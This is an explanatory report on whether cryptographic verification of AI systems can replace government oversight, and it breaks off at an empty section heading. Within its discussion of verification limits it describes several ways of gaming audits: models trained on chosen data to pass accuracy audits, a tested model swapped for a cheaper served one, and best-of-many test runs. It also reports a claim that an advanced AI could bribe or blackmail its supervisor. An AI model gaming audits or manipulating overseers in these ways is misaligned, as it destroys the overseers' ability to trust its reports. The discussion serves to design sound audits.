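# Whether technical verification of AI systems can replace government oversight

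## What verification and government oversight each do

Technical verification of an AI system means using technical methods to establish that a claim about the system is true, without relying on the developer's word. Government oversight means using public authority to set rules for AI developers, obtain information from them, judge their conduct and impose consequences. Developers make many claims about their models, such as how much computing power went into training one, which dangerous requests it refuses and how often it errs on a medical test. Outsiders can rarely check these claims because the model and the records are inside the company. Some writers hope that cryptography and tamper-resistant chips will make the claims so easy to check that governments can leave AI developers largely alone. Others reply that establishing that a claim is true does not by itself hold anyone to account,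 and much of the disagreement is about what accountability means.

### Accountability

The standard analysis of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answering to parliament fits this definition, as does a company answering to a court.

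An actor giving an account usually starts by telling the forum what it did and, after a failure, explaining why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and finally passes judgment. Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens includes it, because without it the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. These consequences range from fines and civil remedies to a ruined reputation. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, had to answer in court and also lost her career because of the publicity.

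The forum need not impose the consequence itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste but usually cannot stop it; parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A body that only investigates can therefore contribute to accountability, provided that someone else has the power to act on its findings.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this definition to AI. He asks whether people can request information from an AI system about its actions, discuss that information with it and sanction it, and finds that in too many cases they cannot. For oversight, though, the developer is the more useful actor to consider, because it may have money and a licence to lose and the model has neither.

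### The four tasks of oversight

*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, was one of the first systematic studies of how governments regulate risk. It divides regulatory regimes into three components: standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification (Regulatory Frontlines, *Brief book review*, 2019). Regulators also have to decide whether anyone is at fault, so it helps to separate judgement from the action that follows and count four tasks: setting standards, gathering information, judging fault and changing behaviour.

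*Setting rules* means deciding what developers owe to other people, such as how accurate a medical model must be before it can be sold. *Obtaining information* includes getting what a developer would rather keep to itself, by demanding documents, entering premises or questioning staff. *Judging conduct* means applying a rule to the facts after hearing the developer's side. *Imposing consequences* covers punishments such as fines, orders to change or withdraw a product, and remedies for harm, such as payments to injured patients.

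Different bodies can do these four tasks. Private organisations can gather evidence, and courts can judge cases that no regulator brought. But some advocates of private checking would not give private bodies the first task. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside bodies that would check AI tools against established requirements, and recommends that they not decide for themselves which risks warrant regulatory intervention. It warns of ideological capture, because choosing the risks also involves choosing whose values count.

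Binding law, voluntary pledges and technical schemes coexist in December 2026. The White House accord with AI companies is a voluntary pledge (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six firms would hire outside auditors under the accord.

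### Verification, evaluation, audit and transparency

Writers on AI use terms such as "verification" and "evaluation" loosely, and arguments about whether verification can replace oversight often depend on that looseness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It defines evaluation as measuring, characterising or analysing the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists the ability to evaluate systems and the ability to verify claims about them as separate capacities. For example, giving a model 5,000 questions about drug doses and counting its mistakes is evaluation, while confirming that someone ran that test on that model and got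 the reported result is verification.

An audit is broader than verification. In the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor may verify some things and evaluate others, and then has to judge what the findings show together. Brundage and colleagues also use "verification" more broadly than this report does, since their sense would cover an auditor who confirms a claim by interviewing staff. This report uses the narrower sense, verification by technical means, because that is the sense relevant to the claim that technology can replace oversight.

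There are good reasons not to take a manufacturer's word that its system is safe. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues on computer systems that make official decisions, describes a radiation machine that was approved for use on patients on the basis of its maker's claims. A subtle software bug let it deliver unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. The article also explains that engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, the precise list of things it must always do. However, such a proof does not show whether the specification is detailed enough, lawful or good policy.

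Transparency means letting people inspect something for themselves. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) calls this passive, whereas an accountable actor has to explain how its system works and why. Bovens similarly argues that openness in government may give a forum what it needs, but does not ensure that any particular forum looks. Those who do look may still miss a problem. *Accountable Algorithms* recounts that Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, went unnoticed for two years, although it came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. The best commercial tools for finding that class of error also missed it.

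Openness also has drawbacks. A tax authority that published the signs it looks for would teach evaders to avoid them, and a developer that published its model would give away its main asset. Much of the appeal of verification is that cryptography lets outsiders check certain facts about a company's file without seeing it.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the functions in general use and calls them secure because nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a file that produces it, or find two different files with the same hash. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. Under SHA-256, a common function, the hash of "hello" is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba, while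 the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Suppose Ada and Ben play a guessing game by post. Ada picks a secret word, and Ben worries that she will switch to another once she has read his guess. So Ada sends him the hash of her word before he guesses. At the end she reveals the word, "hello", and Ben hashes it himself and checks whether the results match. But Ben could find the word early by hashing a whole dictionary and looking for Ada's hash, so she attaches a long random string to her word before hashing and tells him the string only at the end. The hash she sends is now a commitment, which hides the word and binds her to it. *Accountable Algorithms* compares a commitment to a sealed envelope, except that nobody has to guard it, so Ada could print hers in a newspaper.

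Ben may also want to show other people that the commitment came from Ada, so she adds a digital signature. She signs with a secret number, her private key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Ben can show the signed message to a third person as evidence, and Ada cannot easily disown it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this property non-repudiation. These assurances depend on certain computations remaining infeasible. Quantum computers threaten the older signature methods, so the US Secretary of Commerce approved two new standards in August 2024.

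None of this assures Ben that the contents are valid. Ada may have sealed "xqzt", which is not a word, or she may claim to have lost the random string when the game goes badly. *Accountable Algorithms* discusses the same problem in official decisions. If an agency cannot or will not open its commitment, everyone can see that it has misbehaved, but nobody can tell how. The article suggests that an oversight authority might then punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file, much as an American court may presume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavourable to that party. Its preferred solution is to avoid the situation with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the first suggestion shows that a commitment works as a threat only if somebody has the power to draw the inference and act on it.

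### A claim about a hospital model

A trained AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers, so everything that Ada did with a word a developer can do with a model. Take a developer that tells hospitals its model gave dangerous drug advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test cases. A hospital that relies on this one sentence relies on six statements:

1. The test was run as described.
2. It was run on this model.
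3. Customers receive the same model.
4. The test measures danger in real use.
5. No other version is in service.
6. Someone acts if any of this is false.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) ranks results that developers report about their own models lowest, as providing very little confidence on their own. A developer that commits to its test questions and marking rules beforehand cannot quietly drop the awkward cases later. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the developer could still run the test twenty times and report the best run. To deal with this kind of randomness, *Accountable Algorithms* proposes fixing in advance, by a method outside the developer's control, the starting number from which the program derives all its random choices, so that others can replay the run. Marking is harder to verify, because a commitment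 can fix a pharmacist's verdict that an answer was safe but cannot ensure that the verdict is correct.

Hashes suit the second and third statements best, since checking either one means checking whether two files are the same. The hash of the model under test should equal the hash of the model in the hospital. But a developer that computes the hashes alone could report the hash of the tested model while serving a cheaper one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that protected hardware should hash the model and the code that runs it, both during the test and in service. In June 2025, the paper estimated that this was one to four years away. According to the paper, the same approach is possible without such hardware, but easier to fake.

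The fourth statement concerns meaning rather than identity, so checking it depends mainly on evaluation. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent cases without an error, and it takes about 3,000 cases to bring that chance below 5%. This arithmetic assumes that the cases are a fair sample of what clinicians will ask. If the test left out children, or patients on six drugs at once, the figure could be accurate for the cases tested but almost useless for those patients. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore says each finding should apply only to the uses and conditions on its record, and to a particular service rather than to a developer or a family of models in general.

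A hospital that asks the model 50,000 questions a year could receive 49 dangerous answers, and the claim would still be true of its own use. Whether that is tolerable depends on what doctors would have done without the model, how many of the errors a pharmacist would catch, and who bears the harm. Setting the acceptable rate is a rule-making task, however rigorously the model's actual rate is proven.

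The fifth statement is a negative, so it is hard to verify with any method that starts from a file. Matching hashes show that one installed model is the same as one tested model. They don't show whether an older version is still running in a hospital's prescribing software, or whether the developer supplies a modified copy to another customer.

Technology can help with the sixth. A hospital's computers could refuse to run any model whose hash differs from that of the tested one, without an official having to act. That consequence takes effect faster than a court case, but only a mismatch between files triggers it. If the hashes match but the test was a poor guide to danger, the model keeps running, and a patient who took the wrong dose still needs someone who can question the developer, decide whether it was at fault and order it to pay.

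## The argument that verification can replace oversight

Writers in the cryptography industry come closest to arguing that proofs can replace officials. Economists and AI safety researchers have made more careful versions of the argument, which keep a role for government.

### Companies that build proof systems

In *Verifiable AI*, a guest post for the news site CryptoSlate, Felix Xu proposes that companies supply zero-knowledge proofs that their models' outputs are legitimate. He says this technology "ensures accountability without heavy-handed regulation". Xu founded ARPA Network, a cryptography company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He wrote after an executive order by President Trump turned federal AI policy towards faster innovation. Xu does not object to the change, but he worries that financial AI agents now operate under fewer disclosure requirements and that some companies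 will launch products without adequate safety checks.

The promise is vaguer than it looks. Xu does not say which regulations he considers heavy-handed, and elsewhere he asks the industry not to rely "solely" on government oversight, which leaves room for some. He also uses "accountability" to mean information, which on Bovens's definition is only the starting point of an account. His post does not describe anyone questioning the company or say what happens to it if a proof fails.

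The co-founder and chief technology officer of Polyhedra, another company in the field, makes a similar pitch for zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) in TechRadar's *Why AI needs zkML*. The article contrasts "decentralized, trustless verification", which doesn't require trust in any particular person or firm, with methods that depend on "centralized oversight". It also recommends zkML as a way to meet regulatory requirements, which matters only if those requirements remain in place.

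By October 2026 people were making the same argument about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, describes the work of Tricia Wang, who leads a group called the Advanced AI Society. Wang thinks human supervision will be impractical once agents carry out trillions of transactions. She also objects to trusting AI companies to contain their own agents, or trusting an outside evaluator such as METR to watch them. Her group proposes a standard called "proof of control", under which an agent would have to prove that it has authority for what it is about to do and would be unable to falsify its own logs. The Linux Foundation, a major open-source software organization, hosts the first version of the standard. Roberts, who edits *Fortune*'s cryptocurrency coverage, acknowledges that some readers may find the proposal self-serving,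 since the group includes many blockchain figures. In his account, Wang criticizes reliance on companies and private evaluators but does not claim that governments have no remaining role.

### Cowen and Tabarrok on ignorance and regulation

The economic argument is older and more general. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok made it in their 2015 essay "The End of Asymmetric Information", published in Cato Unbound, the online magazine of a libertarian think tank. Information is asymmetric when one side of a deal knows more than the other. The classic example is from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only the bad cars remain, and buyers who realise this offer $4,000.

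Governments have often justified regulation as protection for people who know less than the other party to a transaction. Cowen and Tabarrok argue that mileage records, online reviews and cheap sensors have since supplied much of the missing information. They conclude that much economic regulation addresses problems that have largely gone away.

Cowen and Tabarrok also foresaw something close to verifiable AI. They consider the sale of a company, where the buyer cannot judge the price without seeing the internal accounts, but the seller may not want to show them to someone who could learn its secrets and then not buy. They suggest giving the accounts to an AI system that reports only whether the company is worth the price, and then wiping the system's memory. Zero-knowledge proofs similarly let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

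Joshua Gans replied in *It's Not the End of Regulation* (Cato Unbound, 2015), where he separated the question of whether better information reduces the need for certain regulations from the question of whether technology is what has improved the information. Cowen and Tabarrok then protested in *Symmetric Information Won't Be Perfect* (Cato Unbound, 2015) that they had never promoted the end of regulation. They want to replace some rules and keep or add others, and they prefer rules that help people choose to rules that take choices away. For example, they would like the US Food and Drug Administration to rate medicines, as *Consumer Reports* rates products, and leave more of the decisions to patients and doctors. They also suggest a new rule requiring food labels to carry a code that shoppers can scan.

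Cowen and Tabarrok's argument is also limited to rules that protect buyers who know less than sellers, so it doesn't address harm to people outside the sale. A customer who wants a model for breaking into a hospital's computers may know exactly what he is buying, but the hospital has no part in the sale. Cowen and Tabarrok also stress that buyers and sellers can be equally informed without being well informed. A developer and its customers may be equally unsure how a new model will behave.

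### Provable contracts and verifying chips

Steve Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI* (November 2025), expects AI with roughly human thinking ability by 2030. He thinks today's regulation, which he sees as based mainly on liability, will fail against systems that can hide where they came from. He also rejects the common proposal to keep a human in the loop, arguing that people think too slowly to control such systems and that a system could bribe or blackmail its supervisor. He proposes that people write the rules and machines enforce them.

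Omohundro's method is the provable contract, which he and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2023. Suppose an AI system controls a drug pump, and the hospital allows a patient at most 4 grams of paracetamol in any 24 hours. Someone writes this rule in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. To give a dose, the AI system must submit the amount together with a proof that the patient's total will stay within the limit. A small program checks the proof, and the pump runs only if the proof is correct. The hospital does not have to trust the AI system, because the program rejects any faulty proof, whoever wrote it. Checking a proof is also much easier than producing one. Omohundro mentions a checker for another formal language, Metamath, that takes only 708 lines of code.

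Omohundro says that provable contracts can enforce any constraint that people can state precisely. He concedes that stating these constraints will take enormous effort in each field, although AI can help by translating textbooks and manuals into formal language. But he also says that governments must regulate AGI, that provable contracts "must be integrated with legal systems", and that organisations like NIST could write some of the contracts. He runs Beneficial AI Research, which works on making AI safe, and is promoting an approach he helped to invent.

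In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that policymakers face a dilemma. They can forgo oversight and risk misuse, or impose intrusive oversight and sacrifice privacy. To avoid this choice, Ammann and Dalrymple propose building verification into AI chips. A developer could then prove that a model had passed a safety evaluation, or how much computing power went into training it, without handing the model to anyone.

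Ammann and Dalrymple do not make the strong replacement claim, although their argument sounds like a case for replacing oversight. They want public backing for a three-year research programme costing about $30 million, because they doubt that companies will develop the technology on their own. They present the result as a tool for policymakers, who could use it to block training above a certain size unless the developer has a valid licence. An authority would presumably have to issue that licence. They too have a stake, since the money would support a design from their own earlier reports.

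### The five premises

None of these writers sets out a complete case for the strong replacement claim, that verification makes government oversight of AI unnecessary. Xu comes nearest, and he hedges. But their arguments supply most of the parts, and a complete case would need five premises:

1. *Proof.* Developers can establish facts about an AI system at bearable cost without exposing secrets.
2. *Specification.* People can state what matters about the system as facts of this kind.
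3. *Coverage.* The proofs reach every relevant system and use.
4. *Uptake.* Developers will supply the proofs without compulsion.
5. *Consequence.* A failed or missing proof brings correction without the state.

The strong replacement claim needs all five, because each takes over work that a government would otherwise have to do. If proofs cost too much or reveal too much, someone with a legal right of entry still has to read the developer's records. If nobody can turn "safe enough for patients" into a checkable fact, someone has to judge whether a particular model is safe enough. If a developer never enters a model in the scheme, there is no failed proof to reveal the omission, and finding the model may take a search warrant.

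Uptake of verification matters because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay silent. Cowen and Tabarrok argue that when most people disclose, others draw bad conclusions about anyone who does not, so even a reluctant party may disclose. If that pressure is too weak, the remaining developers will provide proofs only if they are compelled to.

Examples of private correction support the fifth premise, though it may look the least plausible. Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods, could not rely on courts to enforce its sales. According to Cowen and Tabarrok, it still supported millions of dollars of trade, because buyers and sellers rated each other and a bad rating lost them business. They also cite a field experiment in India by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, in which a charity made its teachers' pay depend on photographs they had to take of themselves with their pupils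 at the start and end of each day. Absences fell by more than half, and no official had to impose the consequence. These examples do not show whether anything similar would restrain a large AI developer.

The weak replacement claim, that verification makes some particular rules, inspections or reports unnecessary, requires much less. Suppose a rule requires inspectors to visit hospitals and confirm that each one runs the model the developer tested. If protected hardware can reliably report the model's hash, the visits can stop. Only one fact has to be specified and proved, and only the hospitals under the rule have to be covered. The law can provide for uptake and consequence by requiring hospitals to send the hash or admit the inspectors, and by fining any that do neither.

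Even many examples of verification replacing inspections would not show that it can replace government oversight. Developers might still provide the proof only because the law requires it. Xu's phrase "without heavy-handed regulation" obscures this difference, since it could mean fewer site visits or no regulator at all.

### Why people want a substitute for government

Even someone who doubts the five premises can see why a substitute for government oversight appeals. A computer can check a proof as soon as it arrives, whereas governments make rules slowly and seldom withdraw them. Cowen and Tabarrok complain that the American system produces many new regulations, repeals very few old ones, and deals with problems that peaked a generation ago or earlier. They would like more rules to expire unless deliberately renewed. A rule written for one generation of AI models may take effect after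 developers have moved on to the next. Courts can be slow as well. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a case in which a federal appeals court took 200 days from petition to judgment, although it had agreed to expedite the case.

Officials may also not understand the systems they regulate. Fortune's *Judge* (2026), a news report, says that government lawyers argued at a July 2026 hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The lawyers had a reason to exaggerate, but if a department with such a large budget finds evaluation difficult, a small health regulator will find it harder. With proofs, the developer would do the difficult work of producing the proof, and the regulator would run a program to check it.

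Regulators can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Shirley Svorny gives the licensing of American doctors as an example in *Asymmetric Information and Medical Licensure* (Cato Unbound, 2015). States defend licensing because patients cannot judge medical competence, but Svorny argues that powerful physician groups have used it to limit the number of doctors and restrict what other clinicians may do. This protects doctors from competition and reduces patients' access to care, she argues. Large AI developers could gain in the same way from licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A proof checker applies the same test to every developer, although whoever chooses the test could still choose one that favors some developers over others.

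Inspection can expose secrets too. As the IFP essay points out, developers may have to hand their models to an outside auditor. Otherwise, the auditor cannot be confident which model produced the results, or that nobody changed it afterwards. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and a regulator that held all the leading models would be an attractive one. A proof that revealed only the result would remove the need for those copies.

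The most serious worry is that officials will use their power over AI companies for purposes unrelated to safety. An agency that can keep a model off the market can also protect a favoured company or punish a critic. In 2026 a federal judge found that the US government had punished a critic.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage and subversion, or he might declare it essential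 to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first, on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which warned that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. But by then nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on military systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government's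 remaining reason was "trust", which officials said Anthropic had forfeited by its hostility in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand, but said the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk that the law covers. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. It also found that Anthropic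 had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The law refers to people who "sabotage" or "manipulate" a system. The majority held that motive was irrelevant to the definition and that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent troubling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the court probably would.

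Someone who distrusts government can cite either ruling. If Lin is right, officials tried to make an example of a company for criticising them. If the majority is right, the law lets officials exclude an American company over restrictions it stated openly, and courts will largely defer. The Pentagon's defenders can reply that it was choosing a supplier, and that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools. That reply fits the Pentagon's own purchases better than it fits Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings.

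Still, the dispute is a better argument for limiting officials' discretion than for replacing officials with proofs. The Pentagon used supply-chain laws that would exist without any AI regulation. A signed statement from the hardware might have shown sooner that Anthropic could not alter Claude on military systems, but it could not have settled who decides what Claude may do in a war. Striking down the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic also required a judge's public authority.

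## What a cryptographic proof about an AI system establishes

Purely mathematical methods are a good test of the first of the five premises, proof, because they do not depend on trusting a chip maker or an inspector. During 2026 they came to require far fewer resources, and developers can now prove things about large language models that seemed infeasible to prove a year earlier. The proofs are still narrow and mostly show which file produced which result.

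### Procedural regularity

This way of holding decision-makers to account predates today's chatbots. In 2017, *Accountable Algorithms* set a modest standard, procedural regularity, for computer systems that approve loans or grant visas. The standard requires an authority to apply the same rule to everyone and to fix that rule before knowing whose cases will come up. Others must also be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control any random choices.

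An authority can prove that it followed a fixed rule in deciding a case. It first publishes cryptographic commitments to the rule, the applicant's data and the decision, which fix all three without revealing them. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that this rule, applied to this data, gives this decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the decision. If every applicant's proof refers to the same commitment for the rule, the authority used one rule for all of them.

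The article's main example is the American diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 people a year permanent residence. The State Department puts the applicants from each country in random order and selects those at the top. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they won by secretly helping the United States. The 2012 lottery went wrong because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing the program would have done little to show whether the draw was fair, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and a second run would have produced different winners. Publishing the applications would have exposed the applicants.

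The article proposes that the department commit to the program and the applications in advance. A public ceremony would help produce the program's random starting number. The department would then prove that this program, run on these applications with this number, gives the announced winners.

According to a footnote, the department could add "shills", applications that belong to nobody, and give any visa they won to someone it favored. The proof would still be valid because it covers the list the department committed to, which may not match the list of people who applied. Proofs about AI models have the same weakness, since they also start from files that somebody chose to commit.

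*Accountable Algorithms* proposes these methods to give courts and overseers good evidence when they need it, not to replace courts. If someone challenges a decision, a judge can order the authority to reveal the rule and the data, and can check both against the published commitments. *Accountable Algorithms* also notes that legislators often leave laws vague, sometimes because they could not agree on the details. It therefore advises programmers to design systems that a court can review later, as well as to match a specification.

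### A very small network, worked by hand

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can take the place of the decision rule in the visa example. Consider a network with only six weights, which takes two numbers from a patient's record, 3 and 2. It has two units in the middle:

a₁ = 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4

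a₂ = 1 × 3 − 4 × 2 = −5

Each unit passes its value on if the value is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The values passed on are therefore h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 0. The network combines them with its last two weights, 3 and 5:

y = 3 × 4 + 5 × 0 = 12

The developer wants to convince a hospital that the output is 12 without revealing any of the weights. It first publishes a commitment to all six weights, before seeing the patient's record.

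Next the developer has to express the whole calculation as equations. The multiplications and additions are equations already. For the step that turns negative numbers into zero, with input a and output h, three conditions are enough: h × (h − a) = 0, h ≥ 0 and h − a ≥ 0. The first leaves h only two possible values, 0 and a, and the others exclude the wrong one. A developer that passed on −5 from the second unit would meet the first condition but fail h ≥ 0. For more complicated steps, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a lookup, in which the developer uses a fixed table of all the valid pairs of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair in its calculation is in the table.

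The hospital cannot check the equations directly, because it does not have the numbers. A method called sumcheck lets it test a sum at one random point instead. For the last equation, the developer takes the straight line through the two output weights, w(x) = 3 + 2x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. It does the same for the two middle values, with h(x) = 4 − 4x. It multiplies the lines together and sends the hospital the result:

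g(x) = (3 + 2x)(4 − 4x) = 12 − 4x − 8x²

The hospital adds g(0) = 12 and g(1) = 0 and gets 12, the claimed output. It then picks a number at random, say 5, and works out that g(5) = −208. The developer must supply w(5), which is 13, and h(5), which is −16. Their product is −208, which matches g(5). The commitments in these systems are more elaborate than a plain hash, and they let the developer show that 13 is consistent with the weights it committed to. The value −16 is a new claim about the middle of the network, which the hospital tests in a similar way. It continues working back until it reaches the patient's record, which it already has.

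If the developer falsely claims that the output is 13, it must send a different curve, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two places. Unless the hospital picks one of those, the developer must give a false value for w or h, and a later check will expose it. If the hospital picks from two billion numbers, the chance that the false claim goes undetected is about one in a billion. In larger systems the chance is much smaller. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving the outputs of real language models, and puts the chance of a false claim surviving any one round at about 1 in 10³¹.

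Sumcheck isn't worth using for a sum of two products, but it needs only about 30 rounds for a sum of a billion. The hospital's work therefore stays small however large the model is. In practice, the developer usually computes the "random" number by hashing its own earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties, which *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) defines in the usual way. *Completeness* means that a developer making a true claim can convince an honest checker. *Soundness* means that a dishonest developer cannot convince the checker of a false claim, apart from the tiny chance just described. *Zero knowledge* means that the checker learns nothing about the hidden values beyond what follows from the claim.

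The small example is not zero-knowledge, because the hospital learned that w(5) = 13. With one more point, it could work out the line and both output weights. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by mixing in random numbers. Sable does not, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

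Real models also have to be converted before a proof system can handle them. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the additions, while proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. The developer has to replace the model with a version that uses exact whole-number arithmetic and serve that version to customers. The designer also has to ensure that no value grows large enough to wrap. If the prime were 17, for example, outputs of 12 and 29 would look the same.

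The converted model differs somewhat from the original. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and compared which token (a word or part of a word) each version predicted as most likely to come next. The two versions agreed at 86.3% of positions. Two related models lost no more than 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic after conversion, so conversion may do little damage. But the proof covers only the converted model, so a hospital should ask for safety tests of that version.

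### Inference, training and audits

The small network illustrates a proof of *inference*, which shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. A proof of *training* shows how the model was produced. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that combines a proof of training with later audits. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves, batch by batch, that training on the data produces the weights. A user can then propose a calculation, such as a search of the data for copyrighted works. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the calculation on the same committed files. ZkAudit does not protect against tampering with the data before the developer commits to it.

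Proving training takes much more computation than proving a single run of the model, because each training step includes a run, a calculation of how to correct every weight, and the correction itself. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step of light fine-tuning, in which the developer trains only a small addition to an existing model. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the proof takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run would occupy the same machines for about 250 years.

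A developer can avoid most of this work by proving only how well the finished model performs, not how it was made. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the auditor first fixes the measure, such as how readily the model refuses dangerous requests. The developer then commits to the model, and only then can the auditor choose the test texts. The developer proves the model's score on those texts, which takes the same time however long the training took. For 512 tokens, the paper estimates 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. These estimates add up benchmarks of the main components, so a complete run could take longer.

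The order of these steps matters because a developer who knows the test data beforehand can train a model specifically to pass. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) chose training data so that a model would pass an audit requiring 99% accuracy, but the same model got only about 30% right on fresh examples from the same source. They did not have to break any cryptography, since the proof of the test score would have been sound. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly open to this kind of attack. They propose using test data that are independent of both the model and its training data, which also rules out reusing a secret test.

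A developer can also pass an audit with one model and serve customers another. Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to prevent this in fairness audits, which here check whether two groups of people get favourable decisions at similar rates. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 52% of the other, the auditor compares the gap of 8 percentage points with a published limit. Customers' queries go into the audit under commitments, so the lender cannot alter them later. The auditor then demands proofs for a random sample of the decisions customers received. With a model of 42.5 million parameters, this took 9.7 seconds per query. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's on some standard datasets.

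These methods still have to fit into how companies work. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that connects different proof systems to a company's routine for building and running models. The company's engineers specify the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the file it will examine and the proof method that suits it. Software then produces and tracks the proofs. The paper's example is a regulator's audit of a financial risk model. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat the proofs as evidence, and auditors still decide whether the company has complied with the law.

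### What proofs cost in late 2026

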